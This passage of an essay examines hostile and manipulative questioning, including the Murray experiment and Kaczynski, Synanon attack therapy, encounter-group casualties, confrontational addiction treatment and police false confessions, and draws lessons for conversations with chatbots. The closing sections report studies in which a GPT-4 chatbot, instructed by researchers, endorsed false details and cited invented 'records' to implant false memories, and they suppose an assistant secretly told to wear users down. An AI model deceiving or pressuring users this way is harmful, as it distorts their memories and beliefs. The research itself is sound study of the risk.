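Chase argues that the experiment helped turn Kaczynski into a bomber, starting from evidence that he had been mentally healthy before it. A Harvard doctor who examined him as a new student found him "exceedingly stable" and at ease with people. Decades later, at the request of Kaczynski's lawyers, the testing expert Bertram Karon scored his answers to the Thematic Apperception Test without knowing whose they were. Karon gave him 0 for schizotypy (traits that resemble a mild form of schizophrenia) and 2 for psychopathy, on scales from 0 (no sign of illness) to 10.

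Sally Johnson, the psychiatrist who examined Kaczynski for the court in 1998, reported that during his college years he began to worry about his health, have terrible nightmares and fantasise about revenge on society. Chase also points out that Kaczynski came to fear that scientists were developing ways to control people's behaviour, and that some scientists had in fact deceived and attacked him to study his reactions.

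Several people who knew Kaczynski or the study, including his school counsellor and one of Murray's associates, thought the link possible. Chase is more careful than many who retell the story. He writes that nobody knows what effect the experiment had on Kaczynski, and suggests only that it may have contributed to both his personal anger and his ideas about society.

The evidence that Kaczynski got worse at Harvard is weaker than it looks. Karon's scores come from a test that Kaczynski took in the first year, before the debate, and Chase has no matching test from afterwards. Chase is therefore comparing a blind scoring of answers Kaczynski gave at the time with a psychiatrist's reconstruction more than 35 years later. Even if Kaczynski did get worse, the debate may not have been the cause. He had gone to Harvard very young and, by Chase's own account, had been angry since junior high school.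 About twenty other men went through the same debate, and Chase does not report that any of them became violent. Kaczynski's first bomb came in 1978, some seventeen years after the debate.

*What Happened to Ted Kaczynski at Harvard?* (Dunleavy, 2018) quotes the psychologist Nigel Barber, who thinks the timing may be a coincidence. Johnson had provisionally diagnosed Kaczynski with paranoid schizophrenia, which often first appears in young adulthood. Barber thinks the stress of the experiment could have aggravated the illness, but that the experiment was otherwise one more grudge to fit into a paranoid story. Chase rejects the diagnosis and argues that the experts based it largely on Kaczynski's opinions and odd way of life. If Chase is right, the main rival explanation fails, but that would not show that the experiment was the cause.

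Barber also argued that the procedure was likely to harm vulnerable students because its designers had meant it to break enemy agents. This premise is doubtful because the procedure's closest known predecessor, the OSS interview, was a test for choosing recruits.

Kaczynski's own statements do not settle whether the experiment harmed him. Dunleavy reports that Kaczynski called it "the worst experience" of his life, but gives no source, and the remark is hard to reconcile with the letter about a single unpleasant half hour. Kaczynski also had a reason to play the experiment down. He wanted people to take his political ideas seriously, and they could dismiss those ideas as a symptom if they thought Murray had damaged his mind. He had pleaded guilty rather than let his lawyers present him as mentally ill.

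Kaczynski's file might help. In 2000 the archive's director said it had been permanently removed. But the later description of the data says only that it is unavailable until the subject dies, and Kaczynski killed himself in prison in June 2023.

### LSD and the CIA

Many accounts add that the experiment was part of MKUltra, a secret CIA research programme on drugs, interrogation and behaviour control that began in 1953. A 2023 press account, excerpted on the history site Bunk, describes the study as backed by the CIA. The story gained new attention in September 2026 with a Netflix film in which Russell Crowe plays Murray (Staunton, 2026, *Unabomber review*). Two months later, *CIA Mind Control Experiment at Harvard Led Unabomber to Develop Fantasies* (Kuzmarov, 2026) stated as fact that Kaczynski had been a victim of the programme.

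The evidence linking the study to defence or intelligence work is circumstantial. Murray had worked for the OSS, the debates resemble its stress interview, and he never clearly explained what they were for. In 1948 he asked the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, to fund a system for testing naval officer candidates. Chase looked for direct evidence of defence funding and found none. Stejskal found nothing to connect the study with MKUltra.

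This does not rule out CIA involvement. According to the National Security Archive (2026), a research institute that collects declassified documents, the director of the CIA had seven boxes of MKUltra research files destroyed in 1973. The CIA also hid its sponsorship behind front organisations, so Kaczynski could not have been certain of his letter's claim that it "was not involved". But the destruction of the files is not evidence of what they contained. The question also matters less than the attention it gets suggests, because the source of the money would not change what happened to the students.

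Chase searched at length and found no evidence that anyone used LSD in this study, and Kaczynski did not think he had ever received it. If the team had secretly given the students LSD, their reactions would be poor evidence of the effects of hostile conversation. Murray did take psilocybin, the active compound in hallucinogenic mushrooms, and a former colleague told The Harvard Crimson that Murray did research involving LSD at Harvard.

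### What carries over to conversations with AI

A chatbot can reproduce much of Murray's procedure, though not the spotlight or electrodes. In particular, it can follow the same order of events, in which the students disclosed their beliefs before those beliefs were attacked. Locust remembered the lawyer insulting him over opinions from his essay, which he had never meant as material for a debate. Honest writing about what matters most to a person shows an opponent where that person is unsure and what would hurt them.

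None of the recollections Chase quotes shows the lawyer using the sexual histories or test results. A short essay on philosophy apparently gave him enough material to do harm. People tell chatbots far more than that, often for comfort or advice, and a system that later becomes hostile may have access to all of it.

The students also misunderstood what kind of conversation they were in, so they had to take the lawyer's contempt as real, unlike the OSS candidates who saw through the staff's act. Someone who asks a chatbot to be a merciless critic can discount what it says, at least at first. That is harder for someone who thinks the assistant is neutral when an operator has secretly instructed it to wear them down.

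Diana Baumrind, a psychologist at Berkeley whom Chase cites, objected to deceptive experiments partly because deception can harm subjects who were already emotionally unstable. Because the researchers hid their plan to insult students on film, a student who knew he was close to breaking had no chance to refuse. Defenders of the deception usually reply that a warning would have spoiled the result, since students who expected an attack would have prepared for it. That is true, and it is an accepted drawback of today's rules on informed consent.

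Chase applies the point to Kaczynski, who was among the youngest and poorest of the group, and calls him one of the most vulnerable. Chase also uses Karon's scores to show that he was healthy at the start. Both claims can be true, because a person with no sign of illness may still be young, isolated and easily hurt. If both are true, a test for illness would not have identified him as vulnerable. A warning would not have protected everyone either, since one OSS candidate broke down at the instructions alone.

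The lawyer was older, argued for a living and had come prepared, while the student had expected a conversation. Losing to such an opponent is very weak evidence against one's beliefs, but in the moment it can feel like proof that they are worthless. Users of language models can face a similar mismatch, because a model can produce objections to almost any position in seconds and most users will run out of answers before it runs out of objections.

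The door was not locked, but leaving was hard because the student was attached to machines, being filmed and being paid by the researchers. To walk out, he would have had to pull off the electrodes in front of people he could not see. Small obstacles like these can keep someone in a room for half an hour, but they would hardly work on a person alone with a laptop. A closer parallel is between the film and a saved chat log. The student watched his own humiliation again months later, and a user can reread a conversation at any time, although nobody makes them.

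The team does not seem to have screened out anyone who might be at risk. Murray planned to pick students with extreme scores, since they would make the predictions easier to test. The researchers must have had warning signs, because Naisfield had told them that he saw no purpose in being alive. He still went in to face the lawyer. A chatbot may receive the same kind of warning in ordinary conversation, from a user who then asks it to attack their beliefs.

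## Attack therapy and encounter groups, 1958 to the 1990s

Attack therapy, which uses verbal attack and ridicule as a treatment, began at Synanon, a residential community for drug addicts in California. People there went through about three sessions a week in which they took turns attacking one another, whereas Murray's students each went through one hostile debate.

Charles Dederich, a recovering alcoholic, began hosting a weekly discussion for other alcoholics in January 1958. Drug addicts soon joined. Dederich fell out with the local groups of Alcoholics Anonymous, and in September he and his followers left to form Synanon. Miller and White's 2007 review, *Confrontation in Addiction Treatment*, describes it as the first treatment community run by former addicts.

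### The Synanon Game

Members called the sessions the Game. About a dozen players sat in a circle, and one began by criticising another's appearance, behaviour or character. *Shaved Heads, Snipped Tubes, Imperial Marines, and Dope Fiends* (Pendle, 2012) describes the others joining in as soon as the target tried to answer. They shouted obscenities and accused the target of real and imaginary offences until the target admitted to them and promised to change. Then the group turned to someone else. One former player recalled, "No matter how loud you scream, they can scream louder." The only rules were no drugs and no physical violence.

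Players who defended themselves were attacked more because of Synanon's theory of addiction. Supporters of confrontation believed that addicts had immature characters behind a thick wall of denial, which ordinary sympathetic therapy could not get through, so they treated a player's denial of an accusation as a symptom. Only a confession ended the attack, so a confession was poor evidence that the accusation was true, as with the confessions of the American airmen in Korea.

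Miller and White explain the denial more simply, as the defensiveness most people show when someone accuses or belittles them. A counsellor who expects denial will take this defensiveness as confirmation and push harder. They found no scientific support for the idea that addicts share a personality type or a set of defences. In one study of alcoholism treatment, patients who showed more denial stayed longer and did better.

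Dederich thought people had to be knocked down before they could get up. Players were supposed to release their feelings in the Game and drop the tough image they had needed on the street, so that they could behave responsibly the rest of the time. He predicted that an addict would be ready to leave after three to five years. Many did stay off drugs while they lived at Synanon, but Pendle reports that many relapsed after leaving, and Dederich began to wonder whether addicts should ever leave. Residents also had work, food, constant company and neighbours who reported rule-breaking, so it is hard to say how much the Game helped them stay off drugs.

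Players in the Game also attacked each other's character, a kind of target that Singer and Ofshe later considered especially dangerous. In a 48-hour version called the Trip, exhausted players broke down and hallucinated, though lack of sleep could explain much of this. Synanon became violent in the 1970s. Members beat teenagers whom the courts had sent there, and a lawyer who had won a case against Synanon nearly died after someone put a rattlesnake in his mailbox.

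By then the method had spread. Miller and White count more than 500 American treatment programmes modelled on Synanon by the mid-1970s, and more than 2,000 people without addictions who paid to join Synanon's groups. Hazelden, a well-known treatment centre in Minnesota, put patients in a "hot seat" while other patients went through a list of 23 character traits, 22 of them defects. Hazelden softened the practice in the late 1970s and in 1985 described its old sessions as disrespectful and dehumanising.

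The method changed as it spread. Synanon had used it on hardened street addicts, but later programmes used it on adolescents and people with severe mental illness, and courts and employers sent people who had not chosen it. Synanon's members all gave and received abuse, and they also looked after one another. In professional treatment, only the client was open to attack. Chatbots designed to confront their users are closer to the professional version, since the user cannot hurt them in a comparable way.

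### The Stanford encounter-group study

Encounter groups brought eight to twenty people together to speak honestly, confront one another and express strong feelings. They were meant for healthy people who wanted to grow, and their leaders came from many schools, including Synanon. At Stanford University in the early 1970s, Morton Lieberman, Irvin Yalom and Matthew Miles ran the largest controlled study of these groups, published in 1973 as *Encounter Groups: First Facts*.

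The researchers offered the groups as a course for credit, and 210 undergraduates signed up. They assigned the students to 18 groups at random, balancing for sex, race and previous experience of such groups (Yalom, 1995, *Theory & Practice*). Each group met for 30 hours, either in short weekly meetings or in a few very long ones. Another 69 similar students served as controls and did not join a group. The leaders were experienced and came from nine schools, including Synanon, gestalt therapy, psychodrama and psychoanalysis. Two more groups had no leader and followed tape-recorded instructions.

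Observers attended every meeting and recorded what the leaders did. Students completed a large set of questionnaires before the groups began, just after they ended and six months later. The researchers also asked leaders, fellow members and the students' friends how each student had changed.

A student counted as a casualty if the group had directly caused greater psychological distress or less healthy ways of coping, and the damage was still present about eight months later. The researchers looked for possible casualties among students who had asked for emergency psychiatric help, dropped out, lost self-esteem, criticised the group or started therapy. They also asked every group, "Who got hurt?" They then interviewed the suspected casualties they could reach. *An Examination of the Encounter Group Phenomenon* (Wood, 1974), which summarises the book in detail, reports that fellow members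 were by far the best source for identifying casualties. The leaders recognised only two of the sixteen.

The 16 casualties were 7.8% of the 206 students who started the groups, or 9.1% of those who attended at least half the meetings. The figure of about 9%, which people often quote as the risk of attack therapy, covers all 18 groups. Only two of them had Synanon leaders, and some of the others were gentle.

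### Which leaders and students were most at risk

A leader's school was a poor guide to how the leader behaved. One gestalt leader ran a very successful group, and the other ran the least successful of all. The researchers therefore sorted the leaders by what observers had seen them do. The table combines Wood's account of the results with the number of groups of each type from Smith's early critique, *What Is the Effect of Being in an Encounter Group?*

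| Leader type | Groups | Behaviour | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energizers | 5 | Charismatic, intense and demanding. Most were also warm. | The most casualties, and far fewer large gains than with Providers or Social Engineers |
| Providers | 3 | Caring, and explained a great deal | Many large gains and few casualties |
| Social Engineers | 3 | Steered the group as a whole and rarely stirred up emotion | Many large gains and no unusual risk |
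| Impersonals | 2 | Distant and aggressive | A high casualty rate and no large gains |
| Laissez-faire | 2 | Said little | A few large gains, as many casualties and many dropouts |
| Manager | 1 | Controlled the group through constant exercises | Nobody changed for the better |
| Tape recording | 2 | Gave instructions that encouraged support | No casualties |

Smith gives casualty rates of 17% for the Energizers' groups and 3% for the Providers'. The 17% is the study's closest figure to a rate for attack therapy, but only two of the five Energizers were Synanon leaders. The other three came from gestalt therapy and psychodrama and combined their attacks with a lot of support. Groups averaged about a dozen students, so each extra casualty would raise a separate rate for the two Synanon groups by about four percentage points.

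The numbers for each type are also small. If the groups were of average size, the Providers' 3% was one student and the Energizers' 17% was nine or ten.

Some casualties had reacted badly to an attack by the leader, or by other members while the leader failed to protect them. Others felt rejected, could not produce the emotion the group demanded, or had feelings stirred up that they could not deal with. An Energizer with three casualties in his group called its members too infantile to take responsibility for themselves. He said that most of them did not want to do anything, so he decided to "just go ahead and have a good time myself".

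Students with low self-esteem and poor ways of coping were at more risk, but many of those who gained most had started with the same problems. The casualties differed in that they were more disturbed, thought much worse of other people and had wholly uncritical hopes for the group. Some wanted what only long-term therapy could have given them. Yalom's earlier account of the study, in *New Directions in Group Therapy* (1975), adds that members whom the others saw as deviant were likely to do badly.

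However, some fragile and frightened students came through unharmed because their leaders let them take part as little as they liked. The most successful leader kept asking members how far they wanted to go and stopped when they wanted to. Asking was probably wise, because leaders were bad at noticing who was hurt.

### What participants gained

About a third of the students who started, and 39% of those who finished, had changed for the better when the groups ended. Three-quarters of those who improved stayed improved for at least six months. The most common improvements were being more open with other people, thinking better of themselves and handling problems they had previously avoided. The controls changed much less, for better or worse.

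The students liked the groups more than these results suggest. When the groups ended, 78% of those who had finished called them constructive, and students with a positive view outnumbered those with a negative one by 4.7 to 1. Six months later the ratio had fallen to 2.3 to 1. Even some of the casualties recommended encounter groups to others.

Confrontation does not seem to have produced the gains. Students did better the more their leader cared for them and explained what was happening. Emotional stimulation, which included challenge and confrontation, worked best in moderate amounts. Wood reports that intense confrontation was associated with worse results, and that students who were hurt during the meetings seldom showed any benefit six months later. That counts against the common defence that painful confrontation eventually helps people.

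Yalom's *The Impact of a Weekend Group Experience on Individual Therapy* later tested emotionally intense groups on 33 people already in long-term therapy. Two groups spent a weekend in gestalt therapy that aimed to arouse strong feelings, and a third practised meditation and tai chi. Six weeks later, the gestalt patients were doing better in their individual therapy than the third group on some measures, but by twelve weeks there was no demonstrable difference.

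### Objections to the casualty rate

Smith's main objection is that the researchers counted harm differently in the two sets of students. They counted controls who entered therapy, which came to about two students, or 3%. To find casualties among group members, they used all the searches and interviews described above, which could identify people who never saw a therapist. Smith pointed out that only seven of the group casualties had entered therapy. That is also 3% of group members, so he concluded that the study had not proved the groups harmful.

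The objection is sound, but Smith's own comparison is uneven too. He counts every control who entered therapy, but leaves out group members who entered therapy if the researchers did not consider them casualties. A fair comparison would include every group member who entered therapy, and Smith doesn't give that number. He also treats nine students as unharmed because they had not sought a therapist. The study is good evidence that some students were hurt, but much weaker evidence of how many more were hurt than would have been without the groups.

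Kurzweil (1973) objected to the setting, arguing that a course for academic credit was unlike an ordinary encounter group, where people might also be looking for sex or marriage. He presumed that ordinary groups did more damage. The researchers also thought their design had reduced the number of casualties. But students who need the credit may stay in a group they would otherwise have left.

The students had also chosen to take the course. This matters less for comparing leaders, because each student's group was largely a matter of chance. But the researchers defined the leader types after watching the groups, and some leaders may have become more aggressive because their groups were difficult. All the students were between 18 and 22 and attended the same university, so the rate may not apply to older people or psychiatric patients.

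Other researchers reported far lower rates, largely because they counted different things. The National Training Laboratories, which ran many of the early groups, reported that 33 of 14,200 participants (0.2%) had to leave for disruptive personal reasons. This figure leaves out anyone who stayed to the end but went home distressed. *Damaging Experiences in Therapeutic Groups* draws on interviews with 33 group casualties, so it can show how members, groups and leaders contributed to the damage, but not how often such damage occurs.

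In 1995 Yalom wrote that the encounter-group movement had disappeared, although commercial courses still used its techniques. Confrontation lasted longer in addiction treatment, where 46% of staff in a 2001 survey agreed that "confrontation should be used more".

### Confrontation in addiction treatment

Miller and White reviewed four decades of studies and found no persuasive evidence that confrontation helps people with alcohol or drug problems. Trials in several countries compared it with ordinary care, other therapies or very little treatment:

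- In Norway, 46 patients received either the usual treatment for alcoholism or the same treatment plus an intensive encounter group. Six months later, the encounter group had made no significant difference to their drinking.
- In Australia, seven weeks of confrontational teaching worked no better than one session of advice.
- In a trial that compared confrontational and behavioural group therapy, four times as many people dropped out of the confrontational group.
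- In Texas, 137 older patients entered either a programme with empathic staff or one that confronted them with past failures. A year later, the abstinence rate in the empathic programme was more than twice as high.

The Texas programmes may have differed in more than tone. Several other trials were small, and a small trial can miss a real effect. Still, if confrontation worked as well as its supporters believed, some of these trials should have shown it.

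Most of the trials measured drinking or reoffending, so they provide little evidence about lasting psychological symptoms. Two trials in Canadian prisons are important exceptions. In one, 150 inmates received either the usual regime or daily two-hour confrontational groups. The groups did not improve employment, drug use or arrests, and they lowered the inmates' self-esteem. In the other, 100 offenders received the usual treatment, either alone or with eight weeks of confrontational therapy. The added therapy had no overall benefit, and offenders with low self-esteem reoffended more often if they had received it. Average results can therefore hide harm to the most vulnerable people.

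William Miller had an interest in the outcome, since he helped develop motivational interviewing, a supportive style of counselling that its teachers presented as the alternative to confrontation. The review also groups very different practices under one heading, including shouting at someone in a hot seat and panels at which crash victims told drunk drivers about their losses. The review's strong wording should therefore be treated with some caution, but evidence in favour of confrontation is still missing.

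### Did the counsellor cause the drinking?

The best-known result comes from a 1993 trial by Miller and two colleagues, who randomly assigned problem drinkers to confrontational or supportive counselling. The same counsellors delivered both styles but varied in how well they kept to each, so the researchers also listened to tapes of the sessions. The more a counsellor had confronted a client, the more the client was drinking a year later. The correlation was 0.65, which is strong for research of this kind.

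The clients' own behaviour may also explain the correlation. A client who argues and makes excuses may provoke a counsellor into confrontation, and might have gone on drinking whatever the counsellor did. Random assignment produced part of the variation in confrontation, but the clients may have produced another part, and the correlation cannot separate the two.

The randomised comparison avoids this problem because chance should have spread the difficult clients fairly evenly between the two styles. Clients who received the supportive style cut their drinking by 69%, against 41% for those who received the confrontational style. This large gap is consistent with the correlation, but the sample was so small that it was not statistically significant. The trial therefore leaves open whether confrontation made people drink more. Both groups cut down, so even if confrontation did worse, it may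 have been less helpful without being harmful.

In other experiments, counsellors could raise and lower a client's resistance within one session by switching between a confrontational and a listening style. Clients who resist more in counselling are less likely to change afterwards. Counsellors and clients probably influence each other, with confrontation making clients defensive and their defensiveness provoking more confrontation.

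Studies of empathy also suggest that the counsellor matters. In one, researchers randomly assigned problem drinkers to nine counsellors who all gave the same therapy. Supervisors had ranked the counsellors for empathy before anyone knew the results. The share of clients who did badly ranged from zero for two counsellors to 75% for another, and clients of the more empathic counsellors were still drinking less two years later. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the less empathic counsellors got clients who were harder to treat. But low empathy is not the same as hostility, and the empathic counsellors may have been better in other ways.

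Counsellors can still raise unwelcome facts. Miller and White distinguish helping people to face a problem from attacking them about it, and cite evidence that heavy drinkers cut down after getting a letter that compared their drinking with other people's. The effect of such facts may also depend on how clinicians present them. In one early trial, therapists confronted patients with videos of themselves drunk, and 56% dropped out, compared with 10% of the controls. In a Romanian trial in 2007, a doctor showed patients videos of themselves in severe alcohol withdrawal and calmly explained the symptoms. These patients relapsed less often than the controls, although the same doctor collected the results and knew who had seen the videos.

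## Police interrogation, false confessions and altered memories

Synanon's players treated denial as a symptom and stopped attacking only when they got a confession. A detective who has already decided that a suspect is guilty works in much the same way, but a suspect who confesses may go to prison. Innocent people do confess, and some come to believe that they committed the crime.

### How questioning leads to a confession

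From the 1930s, American police gradually replaced beatings with psychological methods. The most influential is the Reid technique, which John Reid developed in the 1940s. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) reviews how it works and what it does to innocent people.

A detective who uses the technique first interviews the suspect and looks for signs of lying, such as slouching or looking away. Many of these signs do not distinguish liars from honest people. Untrained people correctly tell lies from truth about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, and training does not significantly improve their accuracy. Some innocent people therefore face a detective who is sure of their guilt for no good reason.

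The interrogation takes place in a small, bare room, away from the suspect's family and friends. The detective declares the suspect guilty, interrupts denials, rejects alibis and presents evidence. In the United States the police may invent this evidence, for example by falsely claiming to have the suspect's fingerprint or a failed lie-detector test. The detective may also turn sympathetic and suggest an excuse, such as that someone provoked the suspect. The detective then asks whether the suspect killed in cold blood or by accident, and either answer admits the killing.

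Drizin and Leo (2004), in *False Confessions in the Post-DNA World*, describe police interrogation as a two-step process. The detective first convinces suspects that nobody will believe their denials, then gives them reasons to think that confessing will improve their position. Someone who accepts both points can confess rationally, even if the decision looks disastrous from outside.

The excuses that detectives offer suspects work because people take them as an implied promise of leniency. Kassin and a colleague had people read different versions of a real murder interrogation transcript. When the detective blamed the victim, readers expected a lighter sentence, just as if he had offered one.

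Longer interrogations put more pressure on suspects. Tired people are more suggestible and worse at thinking about consequences, and the immediate rewards of confessing (sleep, a phone call, going home) begin to outweigh a trial that may be months away. In one experiment, people who had stayed awake all night were more likely to sign a false confession in the morning than people who had slept.

Innocent suspects can also be at a disadvantage. In a mock-crime experiment, 81% of innocent participants gave up their right to silence and a lawyer, compared with 36% of guilty ones. Most of the innocent participants said they had nothing to hide. Jeffrey Deskovic, who spent 16 years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him, confessed partly because he "thought it was all going to be O.K. in the end".

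### Compliant and internalised confessions

In a compliant false confession, a person knowingly makes a false confession to escape the situation or gain something. In 1989 five teenagers confessed after long interrogations about an attack on a jogger in New York's Central Park. Each played down his own part and expected the police to release him. They retracted their confessions immediately, but juries convicted them, and it took 13 years to clear their names.

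In an internalised false confession, an innocent person comes to believe they are guilty. In 1973, 18-year-old Peter Reilly found his mother beaten to death. Detectives told him that he had failed a lie-detector test and that the test was infallible. He began to doubt himself, and hours later he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it." He then described a vivid memory of slashing her throat. Reilly seems to have inferred his guilt from evidence he trusted more than his own memory, and the memory of killing her came afterwards.

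Drizin and Leo consider this type the less common of the two. The belief often fades once the pressure stops, but it can last. Police in Nebraska told a group of suspects that evidence linked them to a murder, and a police psychologist suggested that they had repressed their memories of it. When DNA evidence cleared them 20 years later, two of them still had vivid "memories" of the killing.

The distinction matters for chatbots because suspects make compliant confessions to get out of an interrogation, whereas a chatbot user can already leave. An internalised confession depends more on trust in what the questioner claims to know, and someone using a chatbot at home can have that trust too.

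### Measuring suggestibility and compliance

The psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson, one of Kassin's co-authors, devised separate measures for these two weaknesses. The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale tests how far people accept what a questioner implies. The examiner asks misleading questions about a story the person has heard, criticises the answers, and asks again. The *yield* score reflects how often the person goes along with the misleading questions, and the *shift* score reflects how often the person changes an answer after the criticism. Yield depends largely on memory and thinking, while shift has more to do with anxiety and self-esteem.

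The Gudjonsson Compliance Scale is a questionnaire about a person's tendency to go along with requests in order to gain something practical, whatever they privately believe. It relies on people describing themselves accurately, whereas the suggestibility scale records how they behave when tested.

People who have apparently confessed falsely tend to score higher on both measures. A 2021 meta-analysis found a large gap in real cases, more than one standard deviation for both traits. In laboratory experiments, the gap was about a third of a standard deviation for suggestibility and not significant for compliance. Both kinds of study are limited, because researchers often cannot prove which real confessions were false, and ethics committees would not let them apply real interrogation pressure in a laboratory. The traits probably matter, but the size of their effect is uncertain.

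Personality is only part of the risk. Gudjonsson's *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* (2021) lists 17 kinds of vulnerability, as well as the nature of the case and the length of questioning. It also lists protective factors, such as the presence of a lawyer or an independent adult who supports a vulnerable suspect, but people usually talk to chatbots alone.

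### The computer-crash experiment

Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel produced the first false confessions in a laboratory and described them in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996). The experimenter warned students not to touch a particular key, then had them type letters that another person read aloud, either quickly or slowly. The computer then crashed, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing that key. None had pressed it, and all denied it at first. The person reading the letters, who was secretly working for the researchers, then said either that she had seen the student press the key or that she had not seen it. The experimenter asked the student to sign a confession.

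The confession was signed by 48% of students without the false witness and 94% with her. Russano et al. (2005) give the overall rate as 69%. The researchers noted what students said privately to a second confederate, to find out whether they believed what they had signed. Students who had typed fast and faced the witness were more likely to believe they were guilty, and to invent details of how they had done it, than those who had typed slowly without a witness. Fast typing presumably made it harder for them to be sure which keys they had pressed.

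In a later replication, students stood to lose money if they confessed. Even so, 82% signed a confession, and about half of the participants both believed the accusation and made up details. Suggestibility and compliance scores did not predict who did so, which is another reason to be cautious about using these scales to identify vulnerable people.

*So Misunderstood*, published by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), reports that some courts have ruled that the experiment has no merit. A judge might understandably think so, because hitting a key by accident is not a crime. A student who has been typing fast also has little reason to feel certain that they didn't hit the key, so it may be sensible for them to believe a witness who had a better view.

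Later experiments dealt with some of these problems. Russano and her colleagues accused people of deliberately helping someone cheat on a problem-solving task, which people should remember doing. Offering them excuses raised the rate of true confessions, but it raised the rate of false ones proportionally more. Nash and Wade showed people doctored video of themselves stealing from the bank in a gambling game. All of them confessed, and most came to believe they had done it. The stakes were much lower than in a murder case, so the percentages don't apply to police interrogations. But the experiments show that false evidence can cause false confessions, which real cases alone could not prove.

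In a 2023 meta-analysis that Kassin and colleagues cite, presenting false evidence multiplied the odds of a false confession by 2.9, and offering excuses by 2.6, compared with asking direct questions.

### Proven false confessions, and what the sample leaves out

Drizin and Leo collected 125 American cases from 1971 to 2002 in which other evidence proved the confession false. In some, DNA pointed to someone else. In others, there had been no crime, or the person who confessed had been in jail at the time.

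The length of interrogation was known for 44 of the false confessions. The average was 16.3 hours and the median was 12. More than 80% of these interrogations lasted over six hours, whereas more than 90% of routine American interrogations last less than two. Of the 113 people whose ages were known, about a third were under 18 and 63% were under 25.

These figures cannot show how many hours of interrogation it takes to make an innocent person confess, though they are often quoted as if they did. Drizin and Leo found their cases mainly through media and legal databases, and included only confessions that had been disproved. Murder cases made up 81% of the sample, and police may well question murder suspects for longer whether or not they are innocent. Some of the interrogation times came from newspapers, and lawyers sometimes count all the time in custody as interrogation. The sample also leaves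 out innocent people who were questioned for sixteen hours and never confessed, so it can't be used to calculate how the risk of a false confession rises with each hour.

Long questioning still very likely increases the risk. The experiments on sleep loss also suggest this, and *European exonerations* (2026) lists long and repeated interrogation as a risk factor. But these cases provide no basis for setting a safe limit or for converting hours of police questioning into equivalent hours with a chatbot.

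The share of young people among false confessors also means little without their share among everyone the police question. *Confessions and Denials When Guilty and Innocent* summarises a better comparison, based on 873 exonerations in the United States. Among these exonerees, 8% of adults without a known mental disorder or impairment had confessed falsely, compared with 42% of those under 18 and 75% of people with a mental disorder or impairment. These percentages cover only people who were convicted and later cleared, so they don't measure the risk of a false confession in any one interrogation. But the gaps are very large, and laboratory studies also find that younger adolescents sign false confessions more readily than young adults.

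### When a chatbot questions the witness

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that a misleading question can alter what a witness remembers. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot strengthens the effect. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of a shop robbery and randomly assigned 50 to each of four conditions.

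The control group answered no questions before the memory test. A second group filled in a form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false premise. One was about a camera near where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had come on foot. A third group got the same questions from a chatbot that simply asked them one after another. The fourth talked to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, which asked the same questions and commented on the answers. Both chatbots played the part of an AI police interviewer.

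The GPT-4 chatbot had instructions to endorse answers that matched the false details. When a participant agreed that there had been a car, it called the answer correct, said the camera had probably caught the vehicle, and praised the participant's attention. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, it replied that this did not match "the records we have" but said the observation was still valuable. That participant later reported having seen a tattoo.

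The table gives the average share of the five false details that people in each group said they remembered.

| Condition | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form with misleading questions | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only asked the questions | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% figure means that people in that group accepted an average of 1.8 of the five details. Some reports wrongly describe it as the share of people the chatbot misled.

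The chat format itself seems to have added little, since the chatbot that only asked questions did not have a significantly larger effect than the form. The comments made the difference, but they combined techniques including praise, repetition, invented detail and false claims about the evidence, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

After a week, the GPT-4 group's false memories had not faded, and the group was still more confident in them than the controls were in theirs. But the number of false memories in the control group had nearly doubled, perhaps because the first memory test had mentioned the false details. The GPT-4 group therefore had less than twice as many false memories as the controls, down from more than three times as many. Some of the answers may also reflect trust more than memory, since a person who hears that police records mention a tattoo has a reason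 to say yes without being able to picture one.

In *Slip Through the Chat*, a 2025 follow-up from the same laboratory, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or a misleading summary, some discussed the article with an honest or a misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. The misleading summary produced false memories, and the misleading chatbot produced significantly more. Participants also became less confident in their correct memories, which had not happened in the robbery experiment. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* notes that the study tested only immediate recall, and only of material with no personal importance to the participants.

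A chatbot can also make up evidence for its claims. The MIT Media Lab describes a related experiment in which people who saw AI-generated videos based on altered photographs had about twice as many false recollections as people who saw the original photographs.

### Friendly and hostile questioners

The two chatbot experiments show that a polite questioner can alter memories in a short conversation that a person is free to leave. Chan's participants spent only about 10 to 20 minutes with the chatbot. Neither experiment included a hostile interviewer, so they can't show whether insults would have produced more false memories than praise. They also didn't compare the chatbot with a human interviewer using the same words.

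Gudjonsson's two scores, yield and shift, suggest why hostility might add a different effect. A friendly questioner who slips in false details relies on yield. A hostile one who tells people their answers are wrong also brings in shift, and so may particularly affect anxious people with low self-esteem. Such a person might give way to a harsh chatbot just to stop the criticism, even though their memory had not changed.

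Police questioning usually mixes hostile and friendly tactics, and the friendly ones may contribute a good deal to getting confessions. Kassin and colleagues cite an experiment in which offering excuses for the offence was especially effective at getting confessions after the interviewer had built rapport. In another, people inferred leniency from the excuses but still judged the tactic respectful and harmless.

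Internalised confessions may require a break in the pressure. *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* argues that a suspect typically needs time and some relief from stress to absorb a suggestion into memory. Its example is Stephen Miller, one of three men wrongly convicted of a murder in Cardiff. He went through seven interviews of relentless pressure. In the eighth, he began to say, "I could have been there," wept, and asked the officers what he was supposed to have done.

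Interviewers who build trust and ask open questions, such as "describe what happened", get more correct details from witnesses. In the 2023 meta-analysis, accusatory methods had nearly four times the odds of producing false confessions compared with this approach, and they produced fewer true ones. Friendliness is therefore not dangerous in itself, and checking whether the questions contain the answer is a more useful test of their safety than judging the interviewer's warmth.

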